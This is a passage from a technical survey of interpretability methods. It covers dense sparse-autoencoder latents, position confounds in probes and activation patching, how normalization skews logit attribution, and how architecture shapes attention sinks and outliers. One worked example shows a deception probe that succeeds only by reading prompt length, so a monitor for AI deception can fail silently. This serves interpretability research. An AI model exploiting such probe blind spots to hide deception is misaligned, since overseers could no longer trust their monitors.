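To test this, they had the model continue texts of at least 400 tokens, once without steering and once steered toward each member of a pair. For steering, they removed the pair's subspace and then added a vector twice as strong as the latent's earlier activation in that text. A language model judged whether each continuation was more like the passages that had activated the first latent or the second, or whether this was unclear. When steering changed the verdict, the change was in the intended direction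 76.5% of the time for one pair and 81.5% for another. If steering had no effect, about half of the changes should be in the intended direction by chance.

The judge rated 2–5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53–80% when given examples from other texts. This fits the register idea, but a continuation about casinos will seem unrelated to passages about healthcare even if the latent detects some abstract property they share. Sun and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out such a property. The evidence that these directions affect the topic is stronger than the evidence that they have no fixed meaning.

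**Near-nullspace latents** write mostly to directions of the residual stream that the output weights nearly cancel, although these directions can account for much of the stream's norm. Only 0.4% of the final layer's latents, or about 65, meet the criterion, and three-quarters of those are dense. Their direct effect on the logits is small, and the tokens they promote are mostly strings that rarely appeared in training, so direct logit attribution would make them look like noise. Yet removing some of them changes the model's confidence, largely through the final normalization.

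### How sparsity distorts dense information

A standard L0 penalty depends only on the average number of active latents, so it can't distinguish one latent active on half of all tokens from five active on a tenth each. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wanted to get rid of dense latents and added a quadratic term. If latent $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, the penalty is proportional to

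$$\sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right),$$

where $p_0$ sets the rate at which the extra term starts to dominate. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent active on 50% of tokens costs 0.5 × 6 = 3. Five latents that each cover a fifth of those tokens cost 5 × 0.1 × 2 = 1. If the original latent was active in the first half of every paragraph, the SAE can now save two-thirds of the penalty by cutting that half into five pieces.

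Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, and the new penalty removed nearly all the dense latents. Reconstruction was slightly worse than for standard JumpReLU SAEs with the same number of active latents, but automated interpretability scores, weighted by how often each latent is active, stayed about the same or improved. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the penalty made the SAEs better. A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a post about the same method, objected that splitting a truly dense subspace could raise the scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's features. This could happen in the paragraph example, because "second tenth of a paragraph" is easier to describe than a graded signal for position.

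Sparsity can also suppress dense information. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simple case in which an activation is the sum of a stable cue and random variation over many directions:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

Here $v_1$ is the cue's direction and $g$ is a random vector with an average squared length of 1, spread over the other directions. With $a = 2$, $b = 5$ and 100 other directions, the varying part accounts for 25 of the 29 units of squared length, but its standard deviation in any single direction is only 0.5. If the latent threshold is 1.5, the cue always exceeds it, while each of the other directions does so only 0.1% of the time. The SAE then reconstructs the cue and loses about 86% of the squared length. Lowering the threshold to zero would recover about half of the varying part, but would activate about 50 more latents per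 token.

A third possibility is that the SAE spreads a dense variable over many latents. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) proved in *Priors in Time* that an accurate SAE must do this, using different sets of latents for neighbouring activations, when the number of active latents is no larger than the number of ways an activation can vary locally. They also found that activations vary in more ways later in a text, so a fixed number of active latents that is enough at token 20 may be too small at token 500.

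*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) gives an example of such spreading. The vision models it studies add a learned embedding for each of 196 image patches, and SAEs trained on them had latents for particular rows and columns that together covered the grid. Zeroing these latents reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%, while zeroing a random set reduced it only to 99.1%. But 22.9% is still far above the 0.5% expected by chance, and adding back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct raised accuracy to between 57% and 93%. Some position information therefore remains after every latent that looks positional is removed. The model itself may store position as many local signals, in which case the SAE didn't cause the spreading.

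### A real subspace with an arbitrary basis

Whether dense latents are artifacts or real features is easier to settle if the subspace is considered separately from the latents that span it. Suppose two features are each on for 1% of tokens, never together. If two latents match them, the latents' activation rates sum to 2%. If each latent instead blends both features, it must be active whenever either is on, and the rates sum to 4%, so the matching pair is sparser. But if both features are always on, both latents are active on every token whichever directions they use, so training for sparsity does not steer the SAE toward the model's own directions.

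The workshop abstract reports that the dense subspace recurs in SAEs trained from different random seeds, but the individual dense latents don't. Delisle and Tan tested this causally for the largest direction, PC1, which different SAEs rebuild from different latents. They added a small penalty on the total strength of the activations to a TopK SAE for GPT-2. The share of its 50 most important latents that recur across seeds rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. But agreement between seeds doesn't prove that the latents are right. With the penalty, 73% of the top 50 were still only partly aligned with PC1.

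Latents can also fail to recur for reasons other than density. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They too found that unstable latents share a reproducible subspace, but their unstable latents were mostly rare, active on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing the unstable latents had little effect on the model. The latents that rebuild PC1 are only about 1% of a dictionary, so they would barely change these averages.

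The removal experiment and the agreement between seeds make it very likely that the dense subspace is a property of the model. The evidence that individual dense latents are too is much weaker, except for those with a demonstrated function. Some may be blends of several sparse features, as Sun and colleagues suspect. An analysis of dense information should therefore usually study the subspace as a whole rather than individual latents.

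### SAEs with a separate dense part

Several recent designs take dense information out of the sparse dictionary. The simplest, by Delisle and Tan, subtracts PC1. With the same number of active latents, subtracting PC1 reduced the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44% when the SAE's output replaced the model's activations. Reconstruction error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models tested. The method removes only one direction, and most dense latents in Gemma lie mainly outside it.

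*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) gives each dictionary unit a learned subspace instead of a single direction. On GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, this reduced absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one activates in its place. On GPT-2, reconstruction was worse than with SAEs of equal budget.

Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part that a learned attention layer predicts from earlier tokens and a part for new information, and require only the second to be sparse. On web text, their method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, about the same as TopK-style SAEs. The predictable part resembled the slowly changing half of the signal more closely than ordinary SAE latents did (a similarity of 0.75, against 0.35–0.37). It made up 74–81% of the reconstruction's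 norm but alone explained only 11–17% of the variance, so some of it is probably a nearly constant vector, which adds to the norm but adds little variance.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has a similar goal and trains part of the dictionary to give similar activations on neighbouring tokens. That part learned to represent meaning and context, while the rest learned syntax. None of these designs has a separate component for position, so a component that changes slowly across tokens could still mix position with topic.

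### Probes that read position

A probe can use dense directions, and it will use position if position predicts the label. Suppose a researcher trains a deception probe on the last token of each prompt. The honest prompts average 50 tokens, and the deceptive prompts average 80 because they contain an extra instruction. Both groups have a standard deviation of 10 tokens. One direction in the residual stream equals the token's position divided by 10. Another direction responds to deception itself, and its class averages are one standard deviation apart.

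The position direction has class averages of 5 and 8 and a standard deviation of 1, so it separates the classes by three standard deviations, three times as much as the deception direction does. The best linear probe therefore weights position three times as heavily as deception. The table compares this probe's AUROC on three test sets with that of a probe trained on prompts of matched length.

| Test set | Trained on original prompts | Trained on length-matched prompts |
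|---|---|---|
| Same lengths as the original data | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Same length distribution in both classes | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Honest prompts longer than deceptive ones | 0.04 | 0.76 |

Position predicts the label in an ordinary held-out test set just as it does in the training set, so the probe looks nearly perfect. Standardizing the activations doesn't help either. It can correct for the large scale of an outlier dimension, but position still predicts the label after rescaling.

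The easiest control is a classifier trained only on prompt length. In this example it reaches 0.98, so the probe could have succeeded without any information about deception. Testing the probe on prompts of matched length then shows how much it relied on position. For sentence-level data, the distance from the last full stop needs the same check. Projecting out one position direction is a weaker control, since position information remained in the vision models even after every latent that looked positional was removed.

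Such accidents happen with real data. Smith and colleagues were training probes for harmful intent when they noticed that an SAE latent for question marks separated the classes very well. The harmful prompts were all instructions, so only the harmless dataset contained questions. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone.

### Patching between prompts of different length

Activation patching replaces a whole vector, so it moves every dense signal in that vector along with the content. Write the stream at one token as $c + p$, where $p$ is the positional part and $c$ is everything else. Patching in $c' + p'$ from another prompt changes the score $M$ by approximately

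$$\nabla M \cdot (c' - c) + \nabla M \cdot (p' - p).$$

The second term vanishes only if the positions match or the difference between them doesn't affect the model's output. For example, the word "is" comes fifth in "The capital of France is" and eleventh in "My geography teacher told me that the capital of Italy is". If patching the residual stream at "is" from the long prompt into the short one lowers the preference for "Paris" by 3.6, some of that drop may come from the change in position rather than the change in country.

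A third prompt, "My geography teacher told me that the capital of France is", can expose this because it has the right country at the wrong position. If patching from it lowers the score by 0.6, then about 3.0 of the original drop is due to the country, provided the two effects add. The 0.6 may also include an effect of the teacher, because the patch carries over context-binding directions too.

In models with rotary embeddings, patching an activation from one position into another can create an inconsistent state. If an experimenter copies a residual-stream vector from position eleven to position five, the vector may still carry a signal for position eleven, but the model rotates the queries and keys computed from it for position five. Copying keys after the rotation carries over the rotation for position eleven, so attention from later tokens uses their distance from position eleven instead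 of position five. Using prompts with the same number of tokens, and with sentence and paragraph breaks in the same places, avoids both problems.

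## Layer normalization and the attribution of effects

Normalization divides each token's vector by its size, so a component can change the model's output without writing anything in the directions used to compute that output. Tracr's compiled models have no normalization, so tests on them can't reveal this problem.

### What folds into the weights

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, sets out the two common kinds of normalization side by side. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries,

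$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot g + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\rho}\odot g,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the entries, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $\rho$ is their root mean square. The gain $g$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned parameters with one entry per dimension.

Researchers can fold three of these operations into the neighbouring weights without changing what the model computes:

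- **Gain:** multiply each row of the next weight matrix $W$ by the matching entry of $g$.
- **Bias:** add $\beta W$ to the bias of the next layer.
- **Centering:** subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the fixed matrix $I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}/d$, so one can apply that matrix to everything that writes to the stream. Every vector in the stream then has a mean of zero, and $\sigma$ equals $\rho$.

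The remaining step is the division, which no fixed matrix can replace. Doubling $x$ would double the output of a fixed matrix, but it leaves the normalized vector unchanged.

### A component that direct logit attribution misses

Suppose a model has a four-dimensional residual stream and uses RMSNorm with a gain of 1 and no bias. The final residual vector is (8, 6, 0, 0), and one component contributed (8, 0, 0, 0) of it. The logit of interest is computed from only dimension 2 of the normalized vector.

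- With the component, the root mean square is $\sqrt{(64+36)/4} = 5$. The normalized vector is (1.6, 1.2, 0, 0) and the logit is 1.2.
- Without it, the vector is (0, 6, 0, 0) and the root mean square is 3. The normalized vector is (0, 2, 0, 0) and the logit is 2.0.

The component's true direct effect is 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8. Direct logit attribution divides the component by the original scale of 5, which gives (1.6, 0, 0, 0). The entry in dimension 2 is 0, so the method attributes no effect to a component that lowers the logit by 40%.

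The general formula shows what is missing. If $r$ is the final residual vector, $c$ the component's part, $u$ the direction that the logit reads and $s$ the scale, then

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \underbrace{\frac{c\cdot u}{s(r)}}_{\text{direct logit attribution}} + \underbrace{(r-c)\cdot u\left(\frac{1}{s(r)}-\frac{1}{s(r-c)}\right)}_{\text{rescaling of everything else}}.$$

In the example, the second term is 6 × (1/5 − 1/3) = −0.8. This term is proportional to the other components' contribution to the logit, so small changes in scale can matter. If that contribution is 15, a 2% change in scale changes the logit by 0.3.

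### GPT-2 without normalization

Heimersheim removed normalization from GPT-2 Small by fine-tuning, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replace $\sigma$ with a constant, the average standard deviation over the tokens in a batch, so that only linear operations remain. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model irreparably, so they work through it in stages:

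1. Fine-tune the model normally for a short time.
2. Replace the normalization before the first layer's feed-forward block, fine-tune for a few steps so that the loss can recover, and move on to the next layer.
3. Do the same for the normalization that feeds the queries and keys, and then for the normalization that feeds the values.
4. Replace the final normalization before the unembedding and continue fine-tuning.

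An additional loss term penalizes differences in standard deviation between tokens. Without it, the method worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models. The procedure took 300 steps for GPT-2 Small and 800 for GPT-2 XL, roughly 160 to 410 million tokens. As a control, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned each model for the same number of steps without removing its normalization.

The table gives the loss on The Pile, a large collection of varied text. The first three columns leave out sequences containing tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data, such as tabs and control characters.

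| Model | Original | Fine-tuned control | No normalization | No normalization, unfiltered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 2.885 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 2.658 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 2.750 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 130.220 |

On filtered text, removing normalization raises the loss by 0.03 to 0.10 over the original model's. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap to the control. Heimersheim estimated that a 0.05 increase is like shrinking GPT-2 Small from 117 to 93 million parameters.

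The 130.220 for GPT-2 XL comes from just three of the 10,000 test sequences. In each, the high loss begins at a token or combination of tokens missing from the fine-tuning data, such as a tab after a line break. The loss on single tokens then reaches hundreds of thousands or millions, and it stays extremely high for many of the tokens that follow. The median loss is 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

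Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalization can't play a substantial role in language modelling. That seems right for ordinary text, but the three sequences suggest that it also protects the model on unusual inputs. Normalization limits how large the logits can get because it fixes the length of the vector passed to the unembedding. Without it, one strange token can apparently produce logits in the millions.

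### How wrong direct logit attribution is in practice

Baroni and colleagues then compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They divided the average absolute error by the average absolute effect:

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| Fine-tuned control | 58% | 39–75% |
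| No normalization | 0% | 0–0% |

The 0% follows from the algebra, since a constant scale makes the second term of the formula zero. The 49% is more informative, because it means a typical error is about half as large as a typical effect. Some of this error may be harmless, because the paper's formula doesn't subtract the average logit. The error can therefore include a shift that all logits share, which doesn't change the model's probabilities.

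### Attribution patching did not improve

Researchers had also expected normalization to be a major source of error in attribution patching. The gradient of normalization is zero along the input vector, since making that vector slightly longer or shorter doesn't change the normalized result. If a patch turned (8, 6, 0, 0) into (−4, −3, 0, 0), the logit in the example would fall from 1.2 to −1.2, but attribution patching would estimate no change.

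Baroni and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with 480 prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store". They paired each prompt with versions that reordered the names but kept the token count and name positions fixed. They patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to do badly, and measured the normalized difference between the two names' logits. For each layer, they summed the absolute differences between attribution patching and exact patching over all token positions.

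Removing normalization didn't reduce the error. Averaged over layers, the error was 0.026 higher than in the fine-tuned control, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers, so the two models' errors were practically the same. Baroni and colleagues infer that most of the error comes from other nonlinearities. Candidates include the feed-forward activation functions and the softmax, whose gradient almost vanishes when a head's attention is saturated.

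The four-dimensional example helps explain why normalization may matter less for attribution patching than for direct logit attribution. Attribution patching doesn't hold the scale fixed, because the gradient passes through it. The gradient of the logit with respect to dimension 1 is −0.096, so removing the component's contribution of 8 gives an estimated change of +0.77, compared with a true change of +0.80. The gradient can account for normalization fairly well when a patch doesn't turn the vector too far.

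The experiment covers one task in one small model, and fine-tuning may have made other parts of the network more nonlinear to compensate. But it shows that removing normalization isn't enough to make attribution patching accurate.

### Neurons that set confidence through the scale

The model itself uses the scale. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a few neurons in the last feed-forward block that have large output weights but hardly affect any logit directly. They call these entropy neurons, and Baroni and colleagues call them confidence neurons. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

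These neurons write to directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. Writing to them makes the residual vector longer, so the final normalization divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

Suppose a neuron adds 7.5 to dimension 4 of (8, 6, 0, 0), and no logit depends directly on dimension 4. The normalization scale rises from 5 to 6.25, so every logit shrinks by 20%. Two tokens with logits of 10 and 6 now have logits of 8 and 4.8. The first is still more likely, but its odds against the second drop from about 55 to 1 to about 25 to 1.

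Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting a neuron's activation to its average and measuring the change in loss twice, once with the layer normalization scale free to change and once with it fixed. The two results didn't differ significantly for 100 random neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases fixing the scale removed most of the effect. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

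The GPT-2 models without normalization provide a further check. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three confidence neurons stood out in all versions of the model. Ablating them in the original lowered entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without normalization, ablating them changed neither entropy nor loss, which is strong evidence that they act only through the normalization scale.

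The version of GPT-2 Medium without normalization is also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. The disabled neurons probably explain only part of the damage. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three of these neurons in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy fell to that of the version without normalization, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. In GPT-2 XL, removing normalization hardly changed the entropy (2.38 instead of 2.40), and the control's entropy was even lower, at 2.36.

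Some of the near-nullspace latents in Gemma 2 2B have the same function. In their study of dense latents, Sun and colleagues ablated these latents by setting the residual stream to a constant along each one's direction. Ablating one of them had a disproportionately large effect on entropy, and this effect shrank substantially when they held the normalization scale fixed. Ablating others had almost no effect, so a latent that writes to these directions doesn't necessarily regulate confidence.

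Such a neuron or latent can appear to matter a lot when measured by entropy or loss, but very little when measured by how often the top token changes. Direct logit attribution, or ablation with a fixed scale, would show it having almost no effect on any of these scores.

### Self-repair through rescaling

Normalization can also make an important component look unimportant. When researchers ablate an attention head, the correct token's logit often falls by less than the head's direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures this self-repair as the direct effect minus the drop in the logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

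Later heads and neurons cause some of this by changing their own outputs. But even if they stay the same, the final scale changes from $S$ to $S'$, and the logit changes by

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and ablation removes that effect and makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect and the logit falls by only 0.21.

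The scale usually shrinks because a head that promotes the right token tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing its output shortens the vector. Rushing and Nanda looked at one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They compared three kinds of ablation:

| What replaces the head's output | Tokens on which the scale shrinks |
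|---|---|
| Its output on unrelated text | 90.7% |
| Its average output | 98.8% |
| Zero | 100% |

In this model, the last attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel, so only normalization comes after a last-layer head, and any self-repair of such a head must come from the normalization scale. Zeroing the output of another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. In those cases, an ablation score would make the head look harmful to the prediction.

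Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they regard as a rough indication. They measured it on each head's top 2% of tokens and clipped each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the raw values were too extreme to average. Elsewhere they describe it as up to 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. The amount that rescaling makes up for varies a lot between heads and tokens, so no single correction factor can undo it.

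### Freezing the scale

A common workaround is to record each token's scale in the normal run and reuse it after the intervention. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the scale this way or avoiding zero ablation, since both keep the model closer to its normal state. With a frozen scale, ablating a last-layer component that has no other components after it changes the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect.

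But two methods that both hold the scale fixed can agree and both be wrong. In the four-dimensional example, ablating the component with the scale frozen at 5 leaves the logit at 6/5 = 1.2, so the measured effect is 0, as it is with direct logit attribution. In the actual model, removing the component raises the logit by 0.8.

Heimersheim argues that freezing the normalization scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour, because GPT-2 Small performs almost as well after fine-tuning without normalization. This is weak evidence about the original model, because fine-tuning may have replaced whatever the scale was doing. Freezing also hides at least one known mechanism, the entropy neurons. An ablation is therefore worth running both with the scale frozen and with it recomputed, as Stolfo and colleagues did. The difference between the two results is the part of the effect that goes through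 normalization.

### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, apply the same idea to attribution patching. They keep its formula, but replace the ordinary gradient with one that treats some quantities as constants during the backward pass:

- **Normalization:** the scale is constant.
- **Activation functions:** GELU multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$, and RelP holds that factor constant. This gives the slope of the line from zero to the neuron's current value instead of the slope of the tangent.
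- **Gated feed-forward blocks:** RelP halves the gradient where the block multiplies two projections of the same input, because the product would otherwise count the input twice.

RelP needs no more passes through the network than attribution patching does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names swap positions. The table gives each method's correlation with exact patching for five of the eight models they tested, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

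| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models, the exception being attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The improvement is largest for feed-forward outputs. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's correlations are still only 0.55 to 0.62. Correlation also ignores overall size, so estimates that were all half the correct size would still have a correlation of 1.

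In GPT-2, RelP freezes normalization and also changes how the gradient passes through the activation functions. The second change may account for most of RelP's large improvement, which would reconcile these results with those of Baroni and colleagues, who found no improvement from removing normalization. Confirming this would require testing each rule on its own.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used a version of RelP that also holds the attention weights constant to find the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps, needed more neurons and took ten backward passes.

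RelP's advantage disappeared on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether a method can find the connections between whole heads and feed-forward blocks that matter for a task. Arora and colleagues report that RelP and plain attribution patching applied to connections both had an average error of 0.08 over five tasks. RelP's error was lower on the harder science questions (0.15 against 0.18) and higher on the easier ones (0.15 against 0.11). So RelP seems to help most with individual neurons and feed-forward outputs, and less with larger components.

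Like every method that freezes the scale, RelP misses effects that act through the scale. For the component in the four-dimensional example, it estimates a change of 0, whereas ordinary attribution patching estimates 0.77 and the actual change is 0.80. The tests with swapped names would probably not reveal this, because the two prompts in a pair contain the same words and so are likely to have similar scales. A harder test would use pairs in which one prompt leaves the model much less certain than the other.

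## How model design decides which structures appear

A model's normalization and form of attention are design choices that affect whether it develops massive activations, attention sinks and outlier dimensions. A testbed that reproduced all the structure in Llama 2 7B would therefore still be a poor copy of some newer models.

### Four open models

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the attention and residual streams of four large open models on the same texts. They call outlier dimensions "residual sinks" because they found that these dimensions affect normalization in much the same way as attention sinks do.

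| Model | Attention | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Ordinary softmax | Strong | Over 1,000 in dimensions 1423 and 1806 of the first token | Dimension 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary softmax | Present | Present | Present |
| Qwen3-Next | Gated | Weak | None prominent; the largest activation is 38.5 | Dimension 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | Learned sinks | None on real tokens | None found | Present |

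Only the outlier dimensions appear in all four. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, dimension 1423 has a massive activation on the first token and is also unusually large on most other tokens, so leaving out the first token would remove only part of the problem. In Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS, leaving out the first token would probably change very little.

The largest activation may be far above 38.5 in similar models. Qiu and colleagues also trained a 24.6-billion-parameter model that follows the Qwen3-Next design, and its largest activation was 1,960.

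### Gated attention and learned sinks

Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS each give an attention head a way to contribute almost nothing without using a real token as a sink. Gated attention multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version with one gate per head,

$$o_h' = \sigma(x \cdot w_h)\, o_h,$$

where $o_h$ is the head's usual output, $x$ is the normalized stream at the current position, $w_h$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A head with a gate of 0.02 adds only 2% of its usual output, wherever its attention goes. Anyone who weights attention by the length of the value vectors must therefore multiply by the gate as well.

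In a 2025 experiment by the Qwen team on a 15-billion-parameter model, gating reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. A gate shared by all heads also reduced the activations but left 30.1% of the attention on the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) summarizes these results.

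Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in 7-billion-parameter models. Separate gates for each head lowered the sink rate from 46% to 6.4%, but a single gate shared by all heads lowered it only to 31.2%. This makes sense if heads need to switch off at different times. The gate also had to depend on the current state of the stream, since the sink rate was still 41–44% with gates that never changed.

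Gating can weaken an attention sink without removing it. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced one token of a text with an end-of-sequence marker. The marker became the strongest sink in 88–95% of cases without gating and in 71–99% of cases with it. Gating reduced the attention the marker received by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4 but mostly left the sink in the same place.

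A learned sink instead adds one trained number per head, $b_h$, to the softmax. With $s_{tj}$ for the attention score of token $j$ at position $t$, Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, writes the weights as

$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(s_{tj})}{\exp(b_h) + \sum_{m \le t}\exp(s_{tm})}.$$

The weights on real tokens now sum to less than one, and the rest of the attention contributes nothing. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying the ordinary softmax weights by a gate,

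$$\sigma\Bigl(\log \sum_{m \le t} \exp(s_{tm}) - b_h\Bigr).$$

If three tokens each score −10 and $b_h = 0$, the gate is about 0.00014, so the head is practically off. If all three score +10, the gate is almost exactly 1.

In Wang's 350-million-parameter models, the learned sink received 53% of all attention. The first token received 0.7% of the remainder, compared with 11.1% in the model without a learned sink. Its value vector was 101% of the typical length, up from 36%.

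### Outlier-driven rescaling

Qiu and colleagues propose that attention sinks and outlier dimensions both serve to rescale the other entries, sinks in softmax and outlier dimensions in RMSNorm. Both operations divide by a quantity that depends on every entry, so one very large entry shrinks all the others. The large entry itself contributes little to the output, because an attention sink usually has a short value vector and an outlier dimension usually has a small normalization gain. In one of their models, most gains were close to 1, but the gain for the outlier dimension was as low as 0.004.

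They prove a bound on how long the normalized vector can be. Suppose that dimension $k$ is the outlier and let $r = |h_k|/\|h\|$ be its size relative to the whole vector. If its gain is at most $\epsilon$ times the largest gain, then

$$\|\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\|_{\mathrm{rms}} \le \max_j |g_j|\,\sqrt{1 - r^2 + \epsilon^2 r^2}.$$

For example, if a 2,048-dimensional vector has one entry of 100 and the others have a typical size of 1, then $r$ is 0.91, and normalization shrinks a typical entry from 1 to 0.41. If the outlier's gain is 0.006 and the other gains are 1, the outlier is only 0.25 when it reaches the next block. Training a sparse autoencoder on the raw stream would therefore mostly optimize the reconstruction of an entry that contributes little directly to the next block's input, although the entry's size still affects the other normalized entries through the denominator.

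### Training without large outliers

To test whether outliers are useful, Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and suppressed the outliers in several ways:

- **Clipping** caps every value in the residual stream at a fixed threshold.
- **Dynamic Tanh (DyT)** replaces RMSNorm with $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$, applied to each entry separately. A large entry can no longer shrink the others.
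- **Gated normalization** keeps RMSNorm but multiplies each entry of its output by a gate between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from that output. The model can then shrink entries without needing an outlier.

| Attention | Other change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Ordinary | Clipping at 10 or 100 | – | Training diverged |
| Ordinary | Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
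| Ordinary | DyT | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated | None | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated | Clipping at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated | DyT | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated | DyT with a gate after it | 53 | 1.969 |
| Gated | Gated normalization | 430 | 1.951 |

With clipping at 10, training diverged for the model with ordinary attention but succeeded for the one with gated attention, whose loss rose by only 0.003. This suggests that the ordinary model needed its outliers mainly to control attention.

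The evidence that outlier dimensions are useful is weaker, because some of the differences in loss are tiny. Wang trained three copies of a 124-million-parameter model with different random seeds, and their losses differed by up to 0.007. Larger models may vary less, but differences of 0.003 or 0.006 could still be noise. The divergence under clipping and the large gaps for DyT are much too big to be noise. Gated normalization also raised the average scores of two larger models on 11 benchmarks, from 41.7 to 43.1 and from 52.7 to 54.8.

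These results support the idea that the model benefits from rescaling, and that outliers are one way to get it. They don't show that outliers are necessary when the model has another way to rescale. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why rescaling helps training.

Another of their designs multiplies the residual stream by a learned vector just before RMSNorm. With gated attention, the largest activation in the stream fell from 2,800 to 640, and the loss was 1.954. But the learned vector can enlarge a few dimensions, so the outlier reappears inside the normalization step. In a larger model, one of the vector's entries reached 7.19. A researcher who inspected only the stream would underestimate how uneven the normalization's input is.

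### Suppressing massive activations and sinks separately

Sun and colleagues found that massive activations and attention sinks can each be suppressed without suppressing the other, and without measurably worsening language modelling. Their models had 7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
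| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DyT instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gated attention, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 on | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

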